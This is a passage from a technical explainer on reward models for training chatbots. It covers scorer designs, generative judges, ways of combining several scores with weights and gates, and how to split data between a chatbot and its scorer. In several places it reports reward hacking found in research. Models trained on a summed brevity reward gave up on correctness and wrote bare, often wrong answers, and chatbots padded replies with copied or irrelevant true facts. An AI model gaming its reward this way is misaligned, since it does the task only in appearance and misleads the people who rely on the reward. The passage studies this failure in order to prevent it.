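The strength of a preference, m, runs from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". The ordinary loss ignores it, so the team also tried two versions that use it:

margin loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

scaled loss = −m · log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

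The margin version requires a wider gap between the scores for stronger preferences. The scaled version gives strong preferences more weight, as if those pairs appeared several times in the data. In the Jupiter example, where the gap is 0.8, a "much better" label raises the loss from 0.37 to 2.31 with the margin version and to 1.11 with the scaled version.

All the scorers started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and were tested on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the scorer has to give the better of two replies the higher score. The overall result is the average accuracy across four categories: ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

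| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on five criteria | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, ordinary | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch are only 0.3 points apart, which is effectively a tie because sampling error on a test of this size is roughly half a point. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two losses matters less than using all the information in the labels, including the strength of each preference. In the same table, the model trained on helpfulness alone did slightly better than the one with five outputs. This weakens the case for using five outputs to improve rankings, though separate outputs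 are still useful for diagnosing a reply.

The team trained a regression model on helpfulness ratings, then continued training it on preferences with the scaled loss. This gained 0.7 points over the best regression model. The ordinary and margin losses gave no improvement when training continued from the same starting model. The team then reached 94.1 without further training. They took the change that preference training had made to the model's weights and extended it by a factor chosen by search.

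Preferences correlate strongly (0.90) with differences in helpfulness scores, but they can also separate replies that the five-point scale treats as equal. When two replies had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This may explain why simply converting the ratings into preferences gave poor results in the team's early experiments.

However, the combined model's scores no longer follow the rating scale. They ranged from −33.50 to 2.654 on RewardBench replies, whereas a regression model's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4. A developer who wants to filter out replies below a set quality may prefer the regression model, even though it is slightly less accurate.

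A scorer can learn to give both an overall score and a score for each criterion. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts two linear layers on the same language model, one for the overall score and one for the criterion scores. Training minimises the sum of the Bradley–Terry loss on the first layer's output and the squared error on the second's. The preference pairs used for the first loss and the rated replies used for the second can come from different prompts. Scoring a reply takes only one pass through the language model.

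Adding 40,000 preference pairs to the HelpSteer2 ratings and training a 7-billion-parameter model jointly on both raised the average of its criterion scores on RewardBench from 66.0 to 79.9. Most of the gain was in ordinary chat and safety, while accuracy on harder chat rose only from 60.1 to 61.8. Plentiful overall preferences can therefore improve criterion scores when detailed ratings are scarce. When Zhang and colleagues also trained the scorer to weight its criteria, it reached 89.0, just above the 88.8 of the 70-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 regression model. The smaller model had the extra preference pairs and a different starting point, so this comparison does not show that the joint loss alone makes up for a tenfold difference in size.

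### Classifiers for parts of a reply

Regression and Bradley–Terry scorers give a whole reply one score, so a false sentence lowers the score without being identified. The scorers that Wu and colleagues trained on QA-Feedback instead judge each part of a reply at the level of detail where raters could agree. They built these scorers on Longformer, a small language model that handles long inputs and computes hidden states for each token from the text on both sides of it.

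The scorer for relevance, repetition and coherence takes an answer split at sentence boundaries, commas and semicolons. A separator token precedes each piece, and an added layer classifies the piece from that token's hidden state. In training, a piece counts as an error if it overlaps with any words that raters marked as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right label. The input contains the question and the answer but no source passages, which raters did not need to identify these errors.

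The fact scorer works on whole sentences in the same way, but it also takes the passages as input. Raters did not check facts in text they had already marked as irrelevant, so training skips sentences whose only error is irrelevance. Otherwise the scorer would learn to treat unchecked statements as true.

The team trained a completeness scorer with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of whole answers in which one answer was missing less information than the other. For comparison, they trained an overall preference scorer in a similar way. The table shows both scorers' accuracy on the development set.

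| Scorer | What it judges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance, repetition and coherence | Each part of a sentence, error or not | 69.6% |
| Facts | Each sentence, error or not | 77.8% |
| Completeness | Which of two answers is more complete | 70.9% |
| Overall preference | Which of two answers people preferred | 57.2% |

Only the completeness and overall preference figures are directly comparable, because guessing gives 50% on both. The overall scorer, at 57.2%, is not much better than guessing. The two scorers have similar designs, so the difference probably comes mostly from the labels. Wu and colleagues report that raters agreed more about specific faults than about which answer was better overall, and a scorer cannot learn a consistent rule when raters disagree about which answer is better.

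The rate at which two human raters agreed is a better reference point for the other two scorers, and both fall 13 to 14 points short of it. The higher accuracy on facts therefore does not mean that the model performed better on facts relative to people.

The team examined 20 mistakes by each of these two scorers. All 20 relevance mistakes involved background information that the scorer marked relevant and raters marked irrelevant, or the reverse. The scorer rarely marked a direct answer to the question irrelevant. Background information is also the borderline case that makes relevance guidelines hard to write, so a larger model might not fix these mistakes without clearer labels.

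Many of the fact scorer's mistakes were on sentences that summarised a passage in new words. It did better on the most common kind of factual error, a direct answer containing an invented detail or the wrong name from a passage. Direct answers contained more than 80% of the factual errors that raters marked, and the scorer caught more than 80% of those. The scorer may partly be checking whether a sentence's words match the source, which would disadvantage a chatbot that paraphrases well.

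This design gives a policy more specific feedback than one score for the whole reply, because each reward applies to the end of the piece being scored. Raters needed about six minutes per question for either kind of feedback, so the added detail took no extra labelling time. But each piece gets only +1 or −1, so a small slip in a sentence counts as much as a serious falsehood. The fact scorer also needs passages that contain the answer, which are not available in an open conversation. All the training examples came from one small model, and the team did not use the scorers on ChatGPT's answers because the scorers might not work on text from a different chatbot.

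### Judges that write their verdicts

A generative judge is a language model that keeps its ability to produce text. It usually reads a conversation with two candidate replies and writes which is better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares the two main versions. One writes only the letter A or B, and the other writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

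Developers can train a verdict-only judge by supervised fine-tuning, with the correct letter as the target output. If l_A and l_B are the model's logits for the two letters (the values it converts into probabilities), the probability of A, ignoring other tokens, is sigmoid(l_A − l_B). This resembles the Bradley–Terry formula, but each logit depends on both replies, so the judge has no fixed score for a single reply. It may rank reply X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, or change its verdict when two replies swap places. Developers therefore often show it each pair in both orders.

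A reasoning judge is harder to train because preference data normally contains no reasoning to imitate. Raychev and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. The judge generates eight judgements of the same pair of replies and gets a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and 0 for each wrong one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If six of the eight verdicts are correct, each correct judgement gets about +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, and training makes the reasoning in the correct ones more likely. If all eight are correct, every value is zero, so the pair contributes nothing to training.

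This standardisation can cancel a bonus added to the reward. Raychev and colleagues gave a bonus when the majority verdict was right in both orders, which doubled the reward of every correct judgement in a group. Dividing by the standard deviation removed the doubling, so the bonus had practically no effect.

GRPO itself greatly improved accuracy. The task was to predict which of two stories a larger judge preferred. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter judge was right 60.0% of the time. Learning to imitate a larger model's reasoning raised this to 64.7%, and GRPO raised it to 83.2%. At every size tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the verdict-only ones, but training a chatbot with the more accurate judge often produced the worse chatbot.

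The change in training method helps explain why earlier results were less favourable. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained judges to reproduce the justifications raters had written for their choices. These judges scored between 86.1 and 88.4 on RewardBench, while one trained on the verdict alone reached 90.0. All scored below the regression and Bradley–Terry models. Imitating raters' explanations seems to have been a poor way to learn to choose correctly, at least with fewer than 7,000 examples.

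Results improved several months later, with reinforcement learning and a larger dataset. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 comparisons and trained both kinds of scorer on them. They tested the scorers on RM-Bench, where the worse reply may differ from the better one by a single wrong word, and on JudgeBench, which consists of correct and incorrect answers to difficult questions. The best Bradley–Terry scorers reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, compared with 84.2% and 75.1% for the best generative judges. Averaging 32 judgements raised the generative judges' scores to 85.5% and 78.6%.

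Those figures come from scorers trained on different parts of the data. When both designs used all of it, the generative judge led by 82.7% to 78.5% on RM-Bench, but the lead was confined to some subjects:

| RM-Bench category | Bradley–Terry | Generative judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 73.6% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics | 82.7% | 91.4% |
| Code | 66.1% | 75.0% |
| Safety | 91.4% | 90.6% |

Written reasoning helped on tasks where a judge can work through a problem and check the result. It gave no advantage on chat, which is closest to the open conversation where developers most need a learned scorer. The comparison is also imperfect because the generative judge started from a different model than the Bradley–Terry scorer, and that model had already been trained to reason. The team had first tried to train the judge from the same model as the Bradley–Terry scorer, without success.

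A written critique appears to explain the verdict, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts this as an advantage over scorers that return only a number. But there are only two possible verdicts, so a judge can easily be right for the wrong reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found flawed critiques behind 20–30% of correct verdicts, even from leading models. In one example, a judge compares two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution. It says both are factually correct and picks the right one for its better structure, but the human reviewer had found historical errors in the other account. Anyone reading this critique for separate assessments of coherence and correctness would be misled.

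They identified flawed critiques by having another model compare them with human ones, so some sound points that the human reviewer had not made may have counted as flaws. To address the flawed critiques, they gave an extra reward when a correct verdict came with a critique whose main points matched a person's. In tests with two small judges, this worked better than rewarding the verdict alone. Human critiques are expensive, so the team also trained a regression model to predict the reward for examples without them.

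### Which designs are in current use

*RRC* (2026), a paper on training with generative judges, divides mainstream reward models into those that return a number directly and those that generate text. Regression and Bradley–Terry scorers belong to the first group. Their main advantage is that they need little computation, about as much as producing one token, while a generative judge may write hundreds. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues put the difference at more than a hundredfold per judgement and called generative judges much less practical for training chatbots.

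NVIDIA nevertheless used one for that purpose later the same year. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company's report on its language model of that name, describes a judge with 235 billion parameters. The judge reads the conversation so far, the user's new request and two replies, and reasons about their strengths and weaknesses. It then gives each reply a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair from 1, where the first reply is far better, to 6, where the second is. In training, its reward was

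R = −10F − |p₁ − g₁| − |p₂ − g₂| − |p_rank − g_rank|

where p stands for the judge's numbers, g for the correct ones, and F is 1 if the output has the wrong format and 0 otherwise. If the correct scores are 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, and the judge gives 3 and 2 with a ranking of 3, its reward is −2. The formula combines regression's use of ratings with a comparison between replies, and unlike a simple right-or-wrong reward it gives credit for a near miss.

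The chatbot wrote 16 replies to each prompt. To reduce the number of judgements, the developers arranged the replies in a circle and compared each with the next, which took 16 judgements instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each reply is shown first in one comparison and second in another, and its reward is the average of its two scores. If the judge gives both replies in a pair the same score, the ranking breaks the tie. For example, if both replies score 4 and the ranking is 2, their scores become 5.5 and 2.5.

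*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a later NVIDIA model trained with a judge of the same kind, this time comparing all pairs of replies to improve the quality of the reward. *Nemotron 3 Nano* supports its choice of a generative judge with evidence that such judges generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and are harder for a chatbot to exploit. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026) reports that generative judges are increasingly used in chatbot training, and that scoring now competes for computing power with writing replies and updating the policy.

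Classifiers for parts of a reply are less prominent in this recent work on chatbots. They most resemble process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a solution and are commonly used to train models to reason. A scorer can check a mathematical solution one step at a time, whereas the relevance of background information in a conversational reply may depend on the user.

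## How are separate scores combined into one reward?

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each reply, so a developer whose scorers return several has to combine them. The usual method is a weighted sum:

R(x, y) = w₁ · s₁(x, y) + w₂ · s₂(x, y) + … + w_K · s_K(x, y)

Here s_k is the score for criterion k and w_k is the weight the developer gives it. The weights determine how large a gain in one quality makes up for a loss in another.

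### Weights and scales

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues combined three of their scorer's five outputs into what they call a goodness score:

goodness = 0.65 · helpfulness + 0.8 · correctness + 0.45 · coherence

These weights were chosen because they best separated good replies from bad ones on prompts from RewardBench, a benchmark that tests how well reward models rank replies. This is a sensible way to get an accurate ranking, but it does not measure how much users mind factual errors or how a chatbot trained on the weighted sum of the scores will behave.

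Suppose reply A is fully correct but a little less helpful and coherent than reply B, which contains a mistake:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Goodness | Goodness with correctness weighted 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6.8 | 9.2 |

The less correct reply gets the higher reward under the published weights. Correctness has the largest single weight, but the weights for helpfulness and coherence add up to 1.1, so a one-point lead on both outweighs a one-point lead on correctness. Raising the correctness weight above 1.1 would reverse the order, for example by doubling it to 1.6.

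Conflicts like this are uncommon in HelpSteer2's ratings, where helpfulness and correctness mostly rise and fall together. In practice, the formula therefore treats those two scores almost as one, with a combined weight of roughly 1.45, against 0.45 for coherence. But a policy in training writes new replies, and the sum will reward any that resemble B.

Weights are only meaningful if the scores are on comparable scales. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines an overall mark out of 10 from a language model with the share of a prompt's requirements that a reply meets, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose one reply gets 9 out of 10 and meets 20% of the requirements, while another gets 8 and meets all of them. Adding the raw numbers gives 9.2 and 9.0, so the first reply ranks higher. If the overall mark is first divided by 10, the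 totals are 1.1 and 1.8, and the second reply ranks higher.

Weng and colleagues make this conversion and then average the scores, adding a third score from small programs that check requirements such as length. In a controlled test with a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, training on the requirement score alone raised the chatbot's average on three benchmarks from 40.3 to 47.2. Adding the overall mark raised it to 47.8, and adding the programs' score raised it to 49.9. A plain average can therefore work well when the scores mostly agree, but Weng and colleagues acknowledge that it does not resolve severe disagreement between them.

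Even when scores share a range, one that varies less has less influence on the combined reward at the same weight. HelpSteer2's correctness ratings vary about twice as much as its coherence ratings, although both use the same scale. After weighting, a typical difference in correctness changes the goodness score by about 1.0, and a typical difference in coherence changes it by about 0.3. A developer who wants only the weights to determine each score's influence can first standardise the scores, subtracting each score's average over a reference set of replies and dividing by its standard deviation. This is especially important for Bradley–Terry scores, which have no fixed scale.

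Before using the total reward in PPO, Wang and colleagues standardised it, rather than its parts, with the average and standard deviation for HelpSteer2's replies. This leaves the balance between the criteria unchanged. Subtracting the average does not affect the ideal policy, but dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect on it as multiplying the KL penalty β by the standard deviation.

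### Changing the weights and removing scorers

The three scorers that Wu and colleagues trained on QA-Feedback illustrate what the weights do. Their reward is also a weighted sum with a KL penalty, but it is given at several points in the reply. The model receives +1 or −1 for relevance after each part of a sentence, +1 or −1 for factuality after each sentence, and one completeness score at the end. The standard weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

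The team then trained chatbots with three different relevance weights, keeping the factuality and completeness weights fixed. In the table, relevance and factuality are the shares of the text that the scorers passed, and completeness is an average score with no fixed scale.

| Relevance weight | Average length | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 |
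| 0.3 | 99 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 |

As the relevance weight fell, answers became longer, less relevant, more factual and more complete. This is because a small change in a weight can determine whether a whole class of sentences raises or lowers the reward. Suppose the factuality scorer marks a background sentence as factual, but the relevance scorer marks both of its parts as irrelevant. The sentence gains 0.5 for factuality. With a relevance weight of 0.4, it loses 0.8 for relevance, so adding it lowers the total reward by 0.3. With a weight of 0.2, it loses only 0.4, so adding it raises the total by 0.1. Background sentences also tend to draw on the source passages, which helps explain why the longer answers scored better on factuality.

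These figures come from the same scorers that trained the chatbots, so they are weak evidence of real quality. The team also read 30 examples and found the expected pattern in 24.

Removing a scorer altogether had much larger effects. Without the relevance scorer, average length on the development set rose from 102 to 179, because the chatbot copied large amounts of text from the passages. Its completeness score nearly tripled, from 0.266 to 0.742, while the share of text judged relevant fell from 0.516 to 0.249. Without the factuality scorer, the chatbot answered directly, ignored the passages and often invented its answers. Only 64% of its sentences passed the factuality scorer, down from 73.5% before any reinforcement learning. Without the completeness scorer, answers were concise and factual but left out relevant information.

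The scorers also conflicted when all three were used. Relevance rose for the first 250 training steps and then fell, while completeness fell and then rose. Only factuality improved throughout. Later in training, the three scores reached a balance.

Wu and colleagues compared training on three separate scores with training on a single preference score. In their human evaluation of 200 questions, raters preferred the three-score model's answers in 30.5% of cases and the single-score model's in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. That is about 61 wins to 49, a margin that chance could easily produce. The evidence is stronger that training on three scores led to fewer irrelevant and false statements.

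Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, met the same problems with a more modern method. They used a program that splits a reply into claims and checks each one against web searches. Rewarding only the share of claims that were true led to shorter replies, since one safe fact scores as well as fifty. Rewarding the number of true claims as well allowed irrelevant ones. Asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version of their chatbot said he was an immigration attorney and then recited many correct facts about immigration law. Their final reward has a term for each problem:

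R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if the reply beats a reference reply, otherwise 0)

T is the number of claims, and F is the number found to be true. The logarithm makes each additional fact worth less than the one before. A language model compares the reply with the reference reply on relevance and general quality. Chen and colleagues report that the share of false claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points over six test sets, while the number of true facts rose by 23%.

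*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports a less successful independent attempt to reproduce this. The share of true claims rose by only one to three points, and replies contained fewer true facts than before. In 36% of the biographies the trained chatbot wrote, some claims were true but irrelevant to the prompt. The attempt used only a tenth of the original training, so it does not refute the published gains, but it does suggest that adding a relevance term to a sum may not be enough to stop irrelevant facts from raising the reward.

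### Why a large weight may not protect correctness

Correctness has the largest weight in HelpSteer2's formula, but training a chatbot on the combined score made it worse on one test of correctness. The test was a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned chatbot scored 0.6025 on it before PPO on the combined score and 0.5629 after. Over the same training, its score on MT-Bench, which tests helpfulness in conversation, rose from 7.96 to 8.13 out of 10.

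Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy got worse at multiple-choice questions because HelpSteer2's prompts include too few of them, but this can only be part of the explanation. The TruthfulQA score rose to 0.6321 when they applied direct preference optimisation to the same prompts, using people's helpfulness ratings to choose the better reply. It reached 0.6328 after a second round on other prompts, using the goodness score to choose the better reply. Neither the prompts nor the combined score was harmful in those settings, so the drop is probably related to optimising this score with PPO. The team also used MT-Bench to help choose which checkpoint to keep, and it would not have revealed the loss.

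Amatya and colleagues found a similar drop when chatbots answered TruthfulQA in their own words. The chatbot trained with Chen and colleagues' reward lost about 18 points of accuracy, which a lack of practice with multiple-choice questions cannot explain.

A more general problem with sums is that some rewards are easier to earn than others. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. The two goals were compatible, because short correct solutions existed. But a model can always be brief, whereas it solves a hard problem only some of the time. If it succeeds on 60% of its attempts, aiming for correctness earns 0.6 points on average and aiming for brevity earns a full point. When the two rewards were added together, the models learned to write only an answer.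 For example, one model was asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, and it replied only that the answer was 1, when the correct answer is 4.

Giving correctness nine times the weight often did not fix this, because GRPO's standardisation can cancel a weight, just as it cancelled the bonus that Raychev and colleagues gave their judges. Suppose a problem is so hard that none of eight replies is correct, and two of them are short. With a brevity weight of 0.1, the short replies earn 0.1 and the others 0. After standardisation, the short replies get +1.73 and the others −0.58. A brevity weight of 0.5 gives the same result. On such problems, a small weight therefore does not reduce how strongly the chatbot is trained to be brief.

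Standardising each reward separately before adding them does not solve the problem either. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, recommend this method for a different reason. When one of two replies earns nothing, ordinary GRPO gives the other the same training signal whether it earns one point or two, while separate standardisation gives it a stronger signal for two. This improved training in their experiments. But it gives an easy reward and a hard one equal weight, and when Li and colleagues tested a method of this kind, the models again gave up on correctness.

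Liu and colleagues saw a milder version of the same conflict with a limit of 4,000 tokens. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, fell from 55.4% to 50.2% with ordinary GRPO, a much smaller loss than Li and colleagues found with a 200-token limit. An easy reward seems to do more damage the more it conflicts with the main task.

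### Gates and thresholds

The alternative is to make the easier reward conditional on the harder one. In the version that Liu and colleagues tested, a reply earns the length reward only if its answer is correct. More generally, a score s_k counts only when another score reaches a threshold t:

s_k counts in full if s_correct ≥ t, and as 0 otherwise

With this change and separate standardisation, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%. The share of replies over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still below the 85.6% before training.

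Li and colleagues compared several rules. The table gives the reward for each kind of reply, and the last row shows how often a 4-billion-parameter model solved a new problem at least once in four attempts.

| Reply | Equal weights | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Minimum of the two | Gate on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct but long | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
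| Wrong but short | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Problems solved | 22.0% | 21.3% | 21.9% | 58.1% |

Training on correctness alone gave 63.4%, about five points more than the gate, but the gate made replies 44% shorter. Neither the minimum rule nor the gate rewards a wrong answer, but the minimum rule also gives no reward for a correct answer that is too long. Under that rule, a model that cannot yet solve problems concisely gets more reward by guessing. The gate, by contrast, rewards correct answers at every stage of training. Li and colleagues also tried a constrained method, in which the training program adjusts the weights to keep some score above a target, but the resulting model solved only 22.2% of the problems.

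In the HelpSteer2 example, a gate's effect depends on where the developer sets the threshold. If helpfulness and coherence count only when correctness is 4, reply A keeps its 6.5 points and reply B drops to 2.4. If the threshold is 3, both replies pass and B still scores higher. A learned scorer also returns values such as 3.9 and 4.1, and a sharp threshold between them turns that small, possibly mistaken difference into a large difference in reward.

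Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, use a softer gate for SearchLLM, a system that answers search queries on the social media app RedNote. It is the closest of these examples to open conversation. They divide their criteria into two groups. The first covers requirements that every answer must meet, including factual grounding, freedom from contradictions and correct format. The second covers qualities such as whether the answer addresses the user's question, how rich it is and how concise. The reward is the product of the two groups:

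R = B · U

B = [ (s₁ + δ)/(1 + δ) × … × (s_m + δ)/(1 + δ) ]^(1/m)

U is a weighted average of the second group. B is a geometric mean of the m scores in the first group, each between 0 and 1, and δ is a small constant, 0.01, that keeps a single zero from reducing the whole reward to zero. With two requirements, a reply that meets one perfectly and fails the other completely has a B of 0.10, so it loses 90% of its reward. The penalty shrinks as requirements are added. With six, a reply that fails one completely and meets the rest perfectly has a B of 0.46. A developer who considers a false statement unacceptable should therefore keep the first group small or give factual grounding its own factor.

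Compared with a weighted sum of the same scores, the gate raised SearchLLM's average score for avoiding unsupported claims from 0.971 to 0.984 and its score for handling evidence from 0.586 to 0.709. Basic quality fell slightly, from 0.991 to 0.988. These scores come from the reward system itself, so they favour whichever method optimises it best, but human experts who compared answers to 1,000 queries also preferred the gated version to the baselines. In live tests, users repeated their searches 2.81% less often than with the previous system. That system used no reinforcement learning, so the result does not isolate the gate's effect.

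Other recent designs combine the two approaches. *StructReward* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, gives 0.10 for the right format and 0.25 for the right answer, and adds credit for good intermediate steps only if the answer is right, so a wrong answer can earn at most 0.10. Developers can also rank criteria strictly, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as considering lower priorities only when higher ones are tied. Learned scores almost never tie exactly, so developers would have to round them first.

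A gate on correctness alone would still let through the true but useless reply about Jupiter's moons. Multiplying by relevance as well would prevent this. Coherence is a better candidate for the weighted part of the reward, except when the text is too garbled to use.

A gate depends on an accurate scorer. Li and colleagues could check answers against a known solution, which is rarely possible in conversation. The factuality scorer that Wu and colleagues trained on QA-Feedback judged 77.8% of sentences correctly. If its mistakes were independent, it would judge all the sentences in a five-sentence answer correctly 28% of the time, and a gate that required every sentence to pass would reject many true answers. In a weighted sum, a single mistake changes the reward less, so with a scorer this unreliable, a soft gate or a high weight on correctness is probably safer than a strict threshold.

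## What does it mean to train a scorer on validation data, and when is it sound?

"Trained on validation data" can describe three practices. Developers may hold some prompts out of the chatbot's fine-tuning, have people label the chatbot's replies to them, and train the scorer on those labels. They may train the scorer on a dataset's official validation split, which its publishers set aside for checking models. Or they may train the scorer on other data and use the validation examples only to decide which checkpoint (saved version) to keep.

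| Practice | Effect on the scorer | What the examples can still measure |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling replies to prompts held out from fine-tuning | Sets its parameters | The fine-tuned chatbot, but not the scorer |
| Fitting on the official validation split | Sets its parameters | Nothing about this scorer |
| Choosing a checkpoint | Decides which version survives | The scorer's accuracy, with an upward bias |

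Labelling replies to held-out prompts is usually sound, and often better than labelling replies to the fine-tuning prompts. Validation data are meant for choosing a checkpoint. Fitting the scorer on the official validation split is sound only if the developer has other labelled examples to test it on.

### Why fine-tuning prompts make poor training data for a scorer

After enough passes through its fine-tuning data, a chatbot can repeat many of the reference replies almost word for word. Suppose the data include the question of how long Jupiter takes to orbit the Sun, with the right answer. The chatbot will probably answer that question correctly afterwards, even if it gets Saturn's period wrong. A rater finds no error in the reply about Jupiter, and the scorer gains one more example of a good reply. If most of the scorer's training prompts come from the chatbot's fine-tuning data, its training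 examples contain few of the mistakes that the chatbot makes on new questions, which the scorer has to detect during reinforcement learning.

The shortage of errors also distorts the scores. Suppose that 5% of the chatbot's sentences are false on prompts it has memorised and 25% on new ones. Even if false sentences look the same in both settings, a classifier trained on the memorised prompts will underestimate the odds of an error on new prompts by a factor of about 6, because it saw so few errors in training. A sentence with an even chance of being false would get an error probability of 14% and pass as true. In preference pairs, both replies are near-copies of the same reference, so a rater has almost no basis for preferring one.

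How much chatbots memorise is less certain. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on a card game overfitted their training examples and did worse on changed versions of the task. Adding more varied examples that included mistakes and corrections did not help, and the paper concludes that the training method is the cause, not the data. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reopens that question by fine-tuning on matched amounts of data from two different models. A card game is also very different from open conversation, and memorisation depends on the size of the dataset and the number of training passes over it. Developers can check their own chatbot by comparing its error rates on fine-tuning prompts and held-out prompts. If the rates are about the same, holding prompts out gains little.

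Some developers look for the chatbot's errors more actively. In *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* (2024), the fine-tuned model and GPT-4 both answer each prompt, and the prompt stays in the scorer's data only if the fine-tuned model's reply is worse than GPT-4's. This filter would remove most memorised prompts, but a scorer trained mostly on failures may predict failure too often.

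### How projects divide their data

QA-Feedback is a clear example of labelling held-out prompts. Wu and colleagues had 3,853 training questions, 500 development questions and 948 test questions. They fine-tuned the chatbot on 1,000 of the training questions, using answers written by people. The chatbot then answered the other 2,853 training questions and the 500 development questions, and raters marked the errors in its answers. Wu and colleagues trained the scorers on the labels for the 2,853 training questions and used the labels for the development questions to measure the scorers' accuracy, as is usual for development data. The scorers' training prompts were therefore held out only from the chatbot's fine-tuning.

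This arrangement also saves time. Writing an answer took about 15 minutes and marking the errors in one took about 6, so labelling the 2,853 replies took roughly 285 hours, where writing reference answers would have taken about 713. The chatbot might lose useful examples this way, so the team fine-tuned another model on reference answers to all 3,853 questions. On the test set, 75.6% of its sentences passed the fact scorer, hardly more than the 74.9% for the model fine-tuned on 1,000. Reinforcement learning with the three scorers raised the smaller-data model to 81.6%. A model trained against the fact scorer will naturally score well on it, but human raters also found this model's answers more factual than those of the model fine-tuned on all 3,853.

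Other projects split the data three ways, reserving one part for reinforcement learning. *MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used 20% of each preference dataset for supervised fine-tuning, 40% for the scorer and 40% for reinforcement learning with PPO. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data has 112,000 training examples, so the three parts contain about 22,400, 44,800 and 44,800 examples. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used the same proportions.

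The memorisation argument does not apply directly to these two projects, because their preference pairs came from published datasets rather than from the chatbot being trained. Splitting the data is still useful, since the scorer started from the chatbot model, which had already been fine-tuned on the preferred replies. If the scorer had then been trained on the same pairs, it might have learned to pick out the preferred replies because it had seen them before, which would not help it judge new ones.

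Chai and colleagues also say that they trained the fine-tuned model and the scorer on the same dataset "to avoid a distribution gap". If the chatbot learned from summaries of Reddit posts and the scorer from answers to factual questions, the scorer would have to judge text unlike anything in its training data. The shared dataset can still be split, and training the two models on separate prompts from it avoids both this mismatch and the memorised replies.

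Some developers train the scorer on the same examples they used to fine-tune its language model. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), each scorer's language model trains for one epoch on the preferred replies, to learn the chat format, and then for three epochs with the Bradley–Terry loss. Judging by the training curves, the scorers memorised all their training samples, and longer runs gave substantially worse validation results. The experiment did not compare reused data with separate data, so the reuse may not have caused these problems. The results still suggest keeping scorer training short, and a single epoch is common for this reason. Reuse is easiest to defend when data are scarce, fine-tuning was brief and the replies came from other models.

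A scorer's training examples might also leak into the chatbot through the rewards, which would make them unsuitable for testing the chatbot too. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) tested for this by comparing reinforcement learning on prompts from the scorer's training dataset with fine-tuning directly on that dataset. The model trained by reinforcement learning memorised little of the scorer's data, possibly because a reward is a single number and carries little information about the wording of a particular example. The KL penalty may also limit memorisation.

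### What fitting on a validation split gives up

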